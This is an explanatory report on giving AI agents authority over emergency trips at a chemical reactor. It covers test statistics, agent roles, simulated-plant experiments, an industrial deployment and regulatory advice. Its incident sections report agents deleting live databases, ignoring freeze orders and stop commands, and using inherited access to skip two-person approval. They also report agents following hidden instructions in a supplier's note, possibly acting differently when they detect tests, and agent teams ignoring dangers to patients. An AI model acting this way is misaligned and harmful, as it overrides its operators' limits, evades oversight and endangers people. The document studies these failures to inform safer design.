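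The situations a controller faces can change. The Bureau of Indian Standards text distinguishes data drift, in which the readings no longer resemble the training data, from concept drift, in which the same readings now mean something different. Replacing a sensor can cause data drift. On the imaginary reactor, a new catalyst that made the reaction run away at 150 °C instead of 160 °C would cause concept drift. The new catalyst would also make the fixed trip less safe, but the engineers would know which number to review, whereas they might have to retrain a learned model.

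Retraining an agent with data added to reduce one risk can change how it handles others, so the engineers cannot assume that the rest of its behaviour has stayed the same. An agent that kept learning in service would be even harder to check. Adelard thinks that showing that every possible change is safe is likely to be infeasible in most cases.

People can also manipulate a model's inputs. The Bureau of Indian Standards text cites research in which stickers on physical objects caused serious errors in a model's output, and warns that the known defences do not always work. Text can mislead an agent that reads it, as when the office agent followed instructions hidden in a supplier's note. If someone falsely wrote in the maintenance log that the thermometer was faulty, the agent might ignore a real emergency. The fixed trip doesn't read the log, though someone could still tamper with its transmitter.

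Finally, running extra copies of an agent adds little protection. Two valves of the same design usually stick at different times, but two copies of a model given the same readings will tend to make the same mistake. If two independent agents each missed 20 percent of demands, both would miss the same demand only 4 percent of the time, while two identical copies might still do so 20 percent of the time. A fault in the model would also be present at every plant that uses it.

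Using different models should help, especially if different teams train them on different data. But the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software says that no precise method can guarantee that two programs will fail independently. It does not allow a company to claim high reliability by combining several weak systems, such as four with a PFD of 0.1 instead of one with a PFD of 0.0001. When a plant needs two different systems for its most important safety functions and one uses a computer, ONR wants the other to work without one.

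### How many tests are enough?

One way to justify more credit is to test the system on many simulated emergencies. If the true PFD is *p*, the chance of passing *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To support a PFD of 0.001 with 95 percent confidence, the company needs enough tests that a system with exactly that PFD would have only a 5 percent chance of passing them all:

0.999ⁿ = 0.05

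n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The same calculation gives these numbers for other claims:

| PFD to support | Tests without a failure, 95% confidence | Tests without a failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

ONR gives the last figure as about 46,000, and recommends a high level of confidence such as 99 percent for this kind of evidence.

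If one test failed, the company could still support a PFD of 0.001, but it would need about 4,700 tests in all. ONR also expects the company to correct the fault and test the revised version. If the correction means retraining the model, the safest course is to restart the count from zero.

Running the tests is the easy part, because they can be simulated. The imaginary reactor has one real demand a century, so 3,000 real demands would take 300,000 years. A simulated upset that lasts eight minutes, from the alarm to the runaway, can run 3,000 times in 400 hours, or in four hours if 100 copies run at once.

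### Making the tests representative

The calculation is valid only if the tests resemble the emergencies the plant will face. ONR wants engineers to choose the tests at random, in proportion to how often each kind of demand occurs. The tests must not affect one another, and the system must start each one in the same state.

Nobody knows the right proportions for emergencies that have hardly ever happened. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software notes that engineers cannot safely stage real accidents, so they need a simulator, which has to be checked against the plant. The task force also warns against interpolation, because a program that responds correctly to two readings may still fail on a reading between them.

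Suppose the simulator leaves out kinds of emergency that make up 5 percent of real demands, and the agent misses half of those demands. Its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is then at least 0.025, even if it passed all 3,000 tests. That is 25 times the figure the tests seemed to support.

The tests may also be less independent than they look. If engineers made 3,000 tests by slightly varying 29 scenarios, the agent might pass every variation of a scenario or fail every one. The 3,000 tests would then provide little more evidence than 29 independent ones, which is enough to support a PFD of 0.1.

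Engineers can include more of the rare but severe cases in the tests. The Bureau of Indian Standards text suggests including events in proportion to their risk instead of their frequency. This is a good way to look for dangerous mistakes, but engineers then have to correct for the changed proportions before using the agent's failure rate in the tests to estimate its probability of failure on demand (PFD).

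Someone must also decide whether the agent passed a test. A fixed trip passes if the valve closes at 135 °C, but an agent can stop the feed, inject the quench or vent the reactor, and experienced engineers might disagree about which action was right.

Test results are even harder to interpret if the agent can detect signs that it is being tested. The fixed trip responds to a technician's false 140 °C reading exactly as it would to a real one. The agent, however, reads the maintenance log, which lists the planned tests. If it behaves more carefully whenever it detects signs of a test, 3,000 perfect results show only how it behaves in tests. It could also mistake a real emergency for a test and do nothing.

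More tests will not help if the agent can recognise them all from the same clues. The company could keep test schedules out of the agent's records, send test signals through the real sensor wiring, and compare the agent's behaviour in simulated upsets with its behaviour in small real ones. Small upsets are common enough to provide some evidence, but an agent that handles them well may still fail in a serious emergency.

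### Five roles for an agent

How much the agent's reliability matters depends on what the company lets it do. Suppose the reactor's fixed trip misses 1 percent of demands and trips falsely once every ten years on average, while an independent agent misses 20 percent of demands and calls for two false trips a year.

| Role of the agent | PFD | False trips a year |
|---|---|---|
| **Adviser:** warns the operator | 0.01 for the trip alone | 0.1 for the trip alone |
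| **Ordinary controller:** runs the process beneath the fixed trip | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| **Extra initiator:** can start the emergency action, as can the trip | 0.002 | 2.1 |
| **Required approver:** must agree before the trip can act | 0.21 | Almost none |
| **Sole decider:** replaces the trip | 0.20 | 2 |

The calculation is the same as for a human operator. If the agent can start a trip independently of the fixed trip, the combined PFD is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. If the agent must approve each trip, the PFD is 1 − (0.99 × 0.8) = 0.208, slightly worse than removing the fixed trip and relying on the agent alone (0.2). Even an agent as reliable as the fixed trip would roughly double the PFD if the trip needed its approval.

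The roles also differ in what happens if the engineers have overestimated the agent:

| Role | Agent misses 5% | Agent misses 20% | Agent misses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra initiator | 0.0005 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Required approver | 0.06 | 0.21 | 1 |
| Sole decider | 0.05 | 0.20 | 1 |

If the agent never works, the company keeps its existing protection when the agent is an extra initiator, but has none when the agent's approval is required. In ONR's terms, the company can keep its dependence on the agent low by using it only as an extra initiator, even if the company never learns how dependable the agent is.

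**Adviser.** The result depends on the operator. If the operator acts on 90 percent of the agent's correct warnings and rejects 90 percent of the false ones, the combined PFD is 0.01 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.0028, with 0.3 false trips a year. This prevents missed demands nearly as well as an extra initiator, with a seventh of the false trips. But the operator needs time to check each warning, and the imaginary reactor allows only three minutes between the alarm and the trip point.

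An agent that acts as an ordinary controller and shares no sensors or valves with the trip does not change the trip's PFD, but it changes how often the reactor needs the trip. With one demand a century, the trip fails to stop an upset about once in 10,000 years. If the agent halved the number of upsets, these failures would come about once in 20,000 years. If it caused one upset a year, they would come about once in 100 years. ONR is wary of large claims that control systems prevent upsets, and says that such systems together should normally get credit for no more than a tenfold reduction in any one sequence of faults.

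Adding the agent as an extra initiator lowers the PFD from 0.01 to 0.002 only if the agent has its own way of stopping the feed. In Goteti's example, the valve accounted for nine-tenths of the trip's failures. If the same is true here and the agent uses the same valve, the PFD falls only to about 0.0092, because the agent cannot close a stuck valve.

The false trips would also cost more than the agent saves. An independent agent would prevent a loss in 0.8 percent of demands, or once every 12,500 years. In that time it would needlessly stop the feed 25,000 times at £2,000 each, costing £50 million to prevent one loss of £1 million. On these figures, the company should not add the agent merely as a backup to a trip that already covers the same emergency.

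The Bureau of Indian Standards text has its own way of sorting uses of AI, by how directly each one affects a safety function:

| Usage level | Where the AI is |
|---|---|
| A1 | Inside the safety system, where it can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Inside the safety system, but unable to make those decisions, such as a diagnostic tool |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system; B1 if the resulting function can make decisions automatically, B2 if not |
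| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Kept separate, so that it cannot affect the safety function |

The required approver and the sole decider belong in A1. The ordinary controller belongs in C, which includes AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. C also includes AI that provides protection beyond what the plant needs to reach an acceptable risk, so it suits an adviser and an extra initiator for which the company claims no credit.

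A second scale classifies the technology. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, engineers can fill the gaps for Class II with additional methods, and no known methods are adequate for Class III. Deep-learning models are likely to be Class II or III. In 2024 the text offered no accepted way to use Class III technology at any level except D, and at the other levels it allowed a model to learn only before it entered service. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor. Comments on the draft of *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which gives examples of application, closed in April 2026.

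### Emergencies that no fixed trip covers

These calculations assume that the fixed trip and the agent are meant to detect the same emergencies. The best argument for giving an agent trip authority is that it may also recognise emergencies that the fixed trip's designers never considered. The fixed trip has, in effect, a PFD of 1 for those emergencies, so even an agent that missed half of them would be a large improvement.

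At Bayer CropScience, for example, the signs of danger were spread across unread laboratory results, bypassed interlocks and a misleading steam gauge. An agent with access to all of them might have put them together and stopped the feed. A trip based only on temperature or pressure could not have combined this evidence.

Suppose the imaginary reactor has one emergency a century that its fixed trip does not cover, and that the agent recognises 80 percent of such emergencies in time. The agent then prevents an average loss of £800,000 a century by stopping the feed, while its 200 false stops cost £400,000. The company saves money overall as long as the agent recognises more than 40 percent of these emergencies in time.

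The same agent should not control the other two actions alone. Two hundred needless quenches would cost £10 million a century. If the agent vented the reactor each time, it would kill 200 neighbours on average to save about 15 people.

The weak point in this argument is the 80 percent figure. ISO/IEC warns that models learn common situations better than rare ones and may overlook extreme but critical conditions. An emergency the designers never imagined is unlikely to appear in their plant's data. This objection is strongest against a model trained only on that plant's readings. A general-purpose model also trained on chemistry and accident reports might recognise a danger from first principles, but its developers would still need evidence that it does so reliably.

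The company also cannot measure how often unforeseen emergencies occur. With the figures above, the agent is worth using only if they occur at least once every 200 years. A company that has never recorded one cannot tell whether its reactor has them that often.

Using the agent as an adviser avoids most of the false stops. The operator described earlier would act on 72 percent of the uncovered emergencies and only 20 false warnings a century, which gives an average benefit of £680,000 instead of £400,000. However, an operator may reject a correct warning because the evidence for it is hard to see. The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes a driver who does not notice black ice, cannot understand why an autonomous car is driving so cautiously, and takes over.

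Engineers can also use the agent's warnings to design fixed trips. If it repeatedly warns about a rising temperature while the stirrer is stopped, and they agree that the combination is dangerous, they can build a trip for it and test that trip in the usual way. The reactor would then no longer depend on the agent to recognise that emergency.

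## How AI agents have performed in emergencies and with irreversible actions

The failure rates used so far for the imaginary reactor's AI agent, such as missing 20 percent of demands, are hypothetical. To get real rates, a company would need records from a working plant of both the emergencies an agent missed and the trips it caused for no reason. Nobody appears to have published both figures for any real plant. The closest evidence comes from simulated plants, a distillation column in Japan, accidents with files and databases, and experiments on teams of agents.

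### Twenty fault scenarios on a simulated plant

Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, tested agents on a simulated plant that turns isopropanol into acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. Ordinary controllers ran the process, and the plant had 11 interlocks, six of which shut it down. Like an operator answering an alarm, the agents had to fix the fault before an interlock shut down the plant. They could change set points and the feed rate, start a spare pump, or request emergency cooling or a release of hydrogen, but they could not bypass an interlock or change its limit.

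Four small language models each faced 20 scenarios with up to three faults at once. The researchers ran every scenario with five arrangements for checking the agent's proposals, including no check at all. One model, GPT-5 nano, also went through the whole set under a second procedure that let it act again every five minutes, which brought the total to 500 runs. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 scenarios ended in a shutdown. Under the procedure that all four models shared, the number of shutdowns was:

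| Model | No check | Same model reviews the proposal | Written rules | Simulation of the result | Rules and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 7 | 12 | 9 |

The first three models prevented more than half of the shutdowns with or without a check. Llama, the smallest, did much better when it had to justify each action under written rules. A review by the same model made Llama's result slightly worse, and under the second procedure such a review raised GPT-5 nano's shutdowns from 9 to 11. Each combination ran only once, so chance could explain a difference of two, but a reviewer that tends to miss the same things as the agent would probably add little.

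Without a check, Llama gave no command in any of the four scenarios where a single pump had failed and a spare was available. With the written rules, it started the spare within two and a half minutes. The rules may have helped partly by prompting the model to act, but the experiment cannot separate that effect from the effect of blocking bad proposals.

AI agents have sometimes made emergencies worse. In one scenario, a drum of condensed liquid began to leak ten minutes into the run. GPT-5 nano lowered the drum's target level, so the controllers drew liquid out faster. The plant tripped at about minute 23, but would have lasted until about minute 46 with no agent. More information did not reliably prevent this mistake. In several later trials, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini proposed pumping more liquid out of the draining drum even though they had the relevant readings. In another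 scenario, GPT-5 nano's repeated adjustments made the plant so unstable that it tripped after the original fault had gone.

These examples do not give a false-action rate. Every run with an agent contained at least one fault, so the experiment could not show how often an agent would interfere with a plant that was working normally. Vyas and Mercangöz also did not measure how often each check accepted a bad proposal or rejected a good one.

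**Response time.** The average decision took between 8 and 405 seconds, depending on the model and the check, but the simulator paused the plant while the agent worked. In the fastest single-pump failure, the plant tripped about seven minutes after the fault. The monitoring system needed up to two minutes to confirm that something was wrong, which could leave the agent only about five minutes to decide. GPT-5 nano without a check would usually have answered in time. Mistral with the simulation check averaged almost seven minutes and would usually have answered after the trip. Faster computers would help, but a company could not assume it had time for both a slow model and a thorough check.

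The benchmark's scoring also matters for decisions about trip authority, because it counts every shutdown as a failure with a $20,000 penalty and so rewards an agent for keeping the plant running. In four scenarios the column lost most of its cooling, and the researchers found no single permitted action that would have kept the plant within its limits. An early, orderly shutdown might have been the right response in those scenarios, but it would have counted against the agent.

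The numbers are therefore little evidence of how often an agent would miss a life-threatening emergency. The strongest models of late 2026 are also far more capable than these four and might avoid the mistake with the drum. The plant's design is easier to apply to other settings. When the agent made the leak worse, an interlock outside its control still shut the plant down. The simulation was also easier than reality here, because its interlocks always read the plant's true state and never had a faulty sensor.

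Tests more closely related to nuclear power have been less like a real emergency. *A Novel Task-Driven Method with Evolvable Interactive Agents Using Event Trees* (2025) tested emergency advice on a simplified nuclear plant built with a software library for video games. In *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o advised the operators of a test rig but did not control it. It recommended changes in steps of 5 percent with a 30-second pause after each. That pace is sensible for a planned change, but moving a setting through its whole range would take ten minutes, which is longer than the emergency in the imaginary reactor allows.

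### The distillation column at Yokkaichi

The longest record from a real chemical plant comes from ENEOS Materials, which makes synthetic rubber at Yokkaichi in Japan. One of its distillation columns purifies butadiene, a raw material for the rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not done this well.

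The control company Yokogawa automated the two valves with FKDPP, an algorithm that learns by trial and error. Engineers trained it on a simulator built from the plant's data. Operators then spent six months reviewing its recommendations and entering by hand the ones they accepted. The algorithm moved the valves itself for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. After almost a year of further operation, Yokogawa (2023) announced that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted it, and reported that the algorithm used 40 percent less steam than manual control.

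The plant did not give the algorithm responsibility for safety. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, the plant used fixed rules to limit what the algorithm could do and kept its existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems active. Operators could switch the algorithm off and return to ordinary control. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". The published accounts do not name the individual trips or give their set points.

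The algorithm is an ordinary controller beneath a fixed trip. Sakura says it has run for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without problems caused by the model. Yokogawa sponsored the article, and both companies have an interest in the project's success, but four years of routine use is substantial evidence that a learned controller can do this job.

It is much weaker evidence about rare failures. If the algorithm caused problems at random at an average rate of 0.75 a year, it would still have a 5 percent chance of going four years without one:

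e^(−0.75 × 4) = e^(−3) ≈ 0.05

The record therefore rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about one problem every 16 months. Operators used to make one adjustment every 15 minutes, which amounts to about 140,000 routine decisions in four years. But a plant that averages one real demand a century has only about a 4 percent chance of facing one in that time. Even if a demand had occurred, the conventional trips would have handled it.

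In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35-day test to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They had the right to stop it but felt they should ask first. On the imaginary reactor, a phone call could use up much of the three minutes between the alarm and the trip point. The staff later came to trust the system, and one of them put its reliability at "100%". By ONR's distinction, that figure measures how far people depend on the system, and a four-year record could not establish that it is so dependable.

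The technology has since become a standard product. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced that the company would sell a version of its CENTUM control system with built-in AI functions from 19 November 2026. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an AI-written news summary, the learned model runs inside the same controller that handles a plant's ordinary control loops, and operators monitor it the same way. This should make learned control much easier to install, but it also makes it more important to keep the safety instrumented system separate from that controller.

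### Agents that deleted live data

Office and software agents have already taken many harmful steps that nobody had asked for. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, examined 695 reported incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure. They classed 242 of the incidents as high autonomy, meaning that the agent took the lead and people mainly delegated, approved or watched. The following cases come from that group:

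| Agent | What it did | Why the safeguard failed |
|---|---|---|
| Replit's coding agent | Deleted a company founder's live database | The founder had ordered a freeze on changes, but only as an instruction to the agent |
| A Cursor coding agent at PocketOS | Deleted the live database and its backups in about nine seconds | An access token meant for managing web domains also allowed it to delete both |
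| Google's Antigravity | Deleted an entire drive partition while clearing one project's temporary files | The command bypassed the recycle bin |
| An OpenClaw agent | Deleted more than 200 emails | It carried on after its user sent repeated commands to stop |
| Amazon's Kiro | Deleted and rebuilt a live system, which took a service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours | It inherited an engineer's access and so avoided the usual two-person approval |

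Several of these failures have close parallels in process plants. The freeze at Replit was a request that the agent could disregard, whereas an interlock physically prevents the forbidden action. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) also lists lapses in following instructions among the ways such agents failed when controlling a simulated plant. The backups at PocketOS were meant to protect against losing the database, but one token could destroy both, which is a common-cause failure. Kiro got past a two-person check by using someone else's access, much as operators at Bayer used their supervisors' open accounts.

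The OpenClaw case is the best argument for a separate stop button. The user, a director of AI alignment at Meta, could not stop the deletions from her phone and had to get to her computer to end the program, because her stop commands went to the same agent that was misbehaving. The independent manual trip in IEC 61511 avoids this problem. On the imaginary reactor, a button that cut power to the agent's outputs would work even if the agent ignored every message, as long as losing power left each valve in an acceptable position.

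A stop button would not have prevented the damage at PocketOS, because nobody could have understood the situation and pressed it in nine seconds. Wang and colleagues found 60 incidents in which people could see a failure but had no meaningful chance to prevent its effects, and 54 of these involved high autonomy. When an agent can act that fast, a company has to limit in advance what it can do.

#### Undo has to be built in advance

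Wang and colleagues also examined 42 incidents in which people could not repair the harm. They conclude that an action can be undone only if its designers made it preserve what the reversal needs. A recycle bin preserves a deleted file, and a backup preserves a database as long as the command that deletes the database cannot also delete the backup. An "undo" button added later cannot restore data that are already gone. Whether a mistake can be undone therefore depends on which actions the company lets the agent take.

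The same reasoning applies to the vent on the imaginary reactor. Nobody can recover gas released into the open air, but venting into a closed catch tank would keep it on the site, much as a recycle bin keeps a deleted file. The company could then reasonably give the agent more authority, as long as the agent could not bypass the tank.

Agents can harm people who never used them. In one incident, an agent exploring a booking system removed another customer from a waiting list and could not restore that person's place. People living near the reactor would also bear the risk of an agent they don't use, and they have far more to lose.

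The agents in the table took needless, damaging actions during routine jobs, so their records provide no evidence about how often an agent would miss a real emergency. The incidents also cannot be used to calculate a false-action rate, because nobody knows how many times similar agents did the same jobs safely. Public databases mainly contain failures that attracted attention, and an agent that deleted a database is more likely to make the news than one that quietly failed to act.

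The collection does not include every relevant incident even from the two databases. The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 entries their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230 relevant incidents. None of the 23 required a new category, so the omissions affect the counts more than the list of failure types.

The failures in the table did not depend on the kind of work the agent was doing. An agent with access to a vent valve at a chemical plant could also ignore a written prohibition, inherit somebody's permissions or act faster than anyone could respond. A plant has physical barriers that an office computer lacks, and its engineers usually restrict access more carefully, but a failure there could kill people, which no backup can reverse.

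### When a team is less careful than one agent

Companies increasingly use teams of AI agents, in which one agent divides up the work and the others carry it out. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a team is as careful as a single agent running on the same model in *Aligning AI Teams*, which covered five of Anthropic's Claude models. A typical team had one manager agent and eight programmer agents.

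In the most relevant task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and missing a case of sepsis was fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them. That alone brings the average cost to:

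(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between saving money and saving patients. Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, wrote programs whose detection rate was 59 percentage points lower than that of programs written by a single agent. Among 28 sepsis patients, the teams' programs would miss about 16 more. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

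A second task was to write a program that recommended news articles without spreading misinformation. On this task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A company could not have predicted how a team would behave from the single agent's results or from the same team's results on a different task.

#### Diffusion of responsibility

People tend to do less about a problem when others could deal with it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan and colleagues found something similar in the teams of agents. A team was less likely than a single agent to test the finished sepsis program on real data and to discover that it endangered patients. When agents in a team did discover a danger, they more often ignored it, explained it away or treated it as another agent's job.

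Across the five models, a single agent's program caught about 24 percentage points more sepsis cases than a team's. The difference fell to about 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. They estimated that these behaviours explained 84 percent of the gap.

That figure is an estimate, because the researchers did not assign the behaviours at random. Another Claude model labelled them by reading transcripts, and it had access to each run's outcome. It had to support each label with a quotation, but the outcomes may still have influenced its labels. The explanation was also weaker for the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

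Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document of safety requirements for the whole system and to make one agent the safety lead, responsible for the final result and allowed to change any part of it. Together, these measures usually brought the team back to about the level of a single agent.

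#### What this does to voting

The formulas for voting assume that each channel fails at the same rate whether it is alone or one of three, as a thermometer would. The team experiment suggests that an agent's failure rate may depend on whether other agents are present, because their presence can make it less likely to check.

As calculated earlier, two independent agents that each miss 20 percent of emergencies would both miss only 4 percent. But if each agent checks less carefully because the other is also checking, and its miss rate rises to 50 percent, both would miss 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 percent of emergencies, more than the 20 percent that one agent would miss alone. The pair does better than one agent only if each agent's miss rate stays below the square root of 0.2, or about 45 percent.

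This calculation still assumes that the less careful agents make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they all run on the same model, as the agents in each team in the experiment did. The β factor for common causes would not fully correct for the loss of care, because it does not account for a rise in the failure rate when the company adds another channel.

The experiment did not test voting directly, because the agents worked on different parts of one program, while voting channels all assess the same condition. The agents also faced no emergency and had an explicit conflict between cost and safety, so the 59-point gap is not a reliable estimate for a control room. The experiment is most relevant to a plant that divides work similarly, for example with one agent monitoring the feed, another the stirrer and a third the temperature. Each might find its own readings tolerable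 while none of them checked whether the reaction was running away.

A company that wants several agents to vote can make them behave more like separate instruments by having each one assess the whole reactor without seeing the others' answers or knowing that they exist, and by using a simple fixed circuit to count the votes. The company would then have to test the agents in the arrangement it plans to use, because an agent may have a higher miss rate in a team than when tested alone.

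## What rules and proposals say about AI authority over safety actions

A chemical company that wanted to connect an AI agent to a vent valve would find plenty of official advice but few rules written for that decision. Most of the advice covers AI in industry generally or agents in offices. It seldom distinguishes between starting an emergency action and blocking or bypassing one, although only an agent that can block or bypass the action weakens the existing protection.

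### Advice from the cyber security agencies

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) concludes that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the equipment and software that monitor and control physical processes. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with eight other agencies, from seven countries in all.

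The agencies' main reason is that AI may not be dependable enough to make critical decisions alone, and a language model can invent plausible but false information that misleads operators. The agencies also cite drift and decisions that are hard to explain, and warn that false alarms distract operators and cause needless shutdowns. Operators who rely on a model may also miss dangers it fails to detect, and forget how to run the plant without it.

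The agencies aim the warning at language models and similar systems, not at all AI. It would apply to a general-purpose agent on the imaginary reactor. The agencies define AI broadly enough to include the fixed logic in some safety instrumented systems. Their list of established and potential uses includes small pre-trained models that run on a local controller and help maintain a known safe state.

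Read literally, it would stop that agent from closing the feed valve on its own, even if the agent were only an extra way to start a shutdown alongside the fixed trip. A mistake in that role would usually lose no more than an hour's production. The agencies' reasons are a much stronger argument against requiring the agent's approval for a trip, because a single invented reading could then block the shutdown.

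**Human approval.** The agencies advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human takes part in the decision, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. This suits ordinary control, where a pause usually does little harm. In an emergency, requiring approval means the response can fail because of the operator as well as the machine. A company that followed the advice for safety actions would still need a conventional trip that acts without human approval.

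**Fallback.** Any process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and the company should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before the process switches back. On the reactor, a conventional controller could take over the feed if the agent stopped responding. This fallback works less well when the agent makes a plausible mistake, because its performance may look normal until the temperature climbs. The agencies therefore want operators to practise checking the AI against other evidence, including separate sensors and their own senses.

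The agencies state that the guidance is entirely voluntary and does not override existing legal duties.

Six agencies, including the Australian Cyber Security Centre, published joint advice on AI agents in May 2026. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access to critical systems. An emergency action at a chemical plant is not low-risk, so a company that followed this advice literally would not let an agent trip the plant.

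Where an agent has some authority, the six agencies want a human to approve any high-impact action beforehand. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They should sort the agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which would put the reactor's feed valve and its vent in different groups.

The agencies also describe how an agent told to maximise a system's uptime could switch off security updates to avoid restarts. An agent told to maximise a reactor's output would have a similar incentive to bypass a trip. The agencies recommend constraints that agents cannot override and a ban on agents changing their own privileges.

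They were thinking mainly of computer systems, and two of their recommendations would work badly in a plant emergency. One is that an uncertain agent should stop and refer the matter to a human. Stopping is safe for a program that deletes files, but an agent that stops acting during a reactor emergency leaves the feed running.

The other is that high-stakes actions should need agreement among several agents as well as a human's approval. Suppose that two independent agents each miss 20 percent of real demands and that the operator fails to approve 10 percent. If all three must agree before the vent opens, the chance that it opens when needed is:

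0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.576

The vent would stay shut in 42 percent of real emergencies. The same failure rate might be acceptable for a bank transfer, which someone can resend an hour later.

### The route map for British nuclear plants

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) is more permissive. The consultancy wrote it as a research programme for ONR, so it is not ONR policy. Adelard ranks an AI system's risk partly by its autonomy, with systems that inform or advise ranked low, those with limited control medium, and fully autonomous ones high. The rankings are relative, and Adelard points out that an advisory system could still be very dangerous if it misled operators about a critical decision.

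A second ranking combines the consequences of the AI's failures with how easily people or monitoring equipment can detect them:

| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Failures are detectable** | Low | Low | Medium |
| **Failures are undetectable** | Low | Medium | High |

A single agent can belong in both rows. If it closed the reactor's feed valve needlessly, the operators would notice within minutes, but if it failed to recognise a runaway reaction, its inaction would look the same as normal operation. An assessor should therefore rate the two errors separately, and will usually rate the missed emergency as worse. Adelard left the frequency of failures out of the ranking because it may be very difficult to estimate, especially for situations unlike the training data.

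Adelard then proposes to introduce AI in four stages, starting with the easiest cases to justify:

- **Minimal safety risk.** The AI predicts maintenance needs or draws operators' attention to particular alarms.
- **Some safety risk, which other equipment can contain.** One example is an AI trip with a conventional system or an operator as backup.
- **Some safety risk, which other equipment cannot easily contain.** The consequences must be tolerable, for instance because the plant has a safe state. A simpler and more explainable model might check the main one and veto its outputs.
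- **Safety-critical use under tight constraints.** The company would have to show that using AI keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable, and might have to rule out full autonomy without effective human supervision.

The AI trip in the second stage is the clearest case in these documents of an AI being allowed to start an emergency action. It corresponds to the extra initiator on the imaginary reactor. Adelard notes that false trips would cause outages, so the AI would have to be reliable enough to justify using it.

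A fixed trip is a better backup than an operator. It works just as well when the AI sends no signal, whereas an operator may have learned to wait for the AI, like the drivers in the cruise-control experiment.

The veto in the third stage could save lives if a simple rule stopped the agent from venting towards a school, but the same veto over the feed valve would mainly add another way for the shutdown to fail.

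Adelard judges that the nuclear industry is still early in a first phase of research that should take one or two years. AI components for uses that demand only modest reliability would come in a second phase, and critical systems in a third, which it puts at three to ten years. Adelard recommends learning how to assess systems with limited control before attempting fully autonomous ones.

### ONR's draft principles

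ONR's own draft safety principles are closer to taking effect. ONR (2026) consulted on them from 27 July to 18 September and planned to publish the final version by the end of the year. The Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) gives December as the expected publication month.

The draft replaces "computer-based safety systems" with "programmable safety systems". ONR made this change to include devices such as field-programmable gate arrays (chips that engineers can configure after manufacture), not to accommodate AI.

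The principle on programmable systems has no separate test for learned models. ONR would ask for the same evidence as for any other software in a safety system, that it was produced well and assessed independently, so the lack of a full specification would again count against a learned model. If nobody can show that a single system is reliable, the company may combine systems that use different technologies. Under another principle, designers should avoid complexity in safety systems, or else show that the complex system is reliable.

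The draft is stricter about blocking and bypassing. It keeps ONR's rule against cancelling a correct safety action, and says nobody should be able to change a safety system's logic, configuration or data except through secured maintenance equipment under strict administrative control. An agent that could raise a trip point with a software command would break the second rule. ONR also wants designers to avoid connecting a safety system to systems outside the facility, which would be an obstacle for an agent running in a remote data centre.

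Under the principles, an agent that only controls the process should not place too many demands on the safety system, and the company should show that the agent and the safety system are separate enough for the agent not to interfere. Together, the principles leave some room for an agent that starts a shutdown through its own valve, but almost none for one that can switch off a trip.

### International standards and EU law

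ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned successor to the technical report that sorts AI into classes and usage levels, is meant to cover learned models in more detail. Its three parts cover requirements, guidance and examples, and the examples part was still a draft in spring 2026. A technical specification has less standing than a full international standard, and companies need not follow it unless a law, regulator or contract requires them to.

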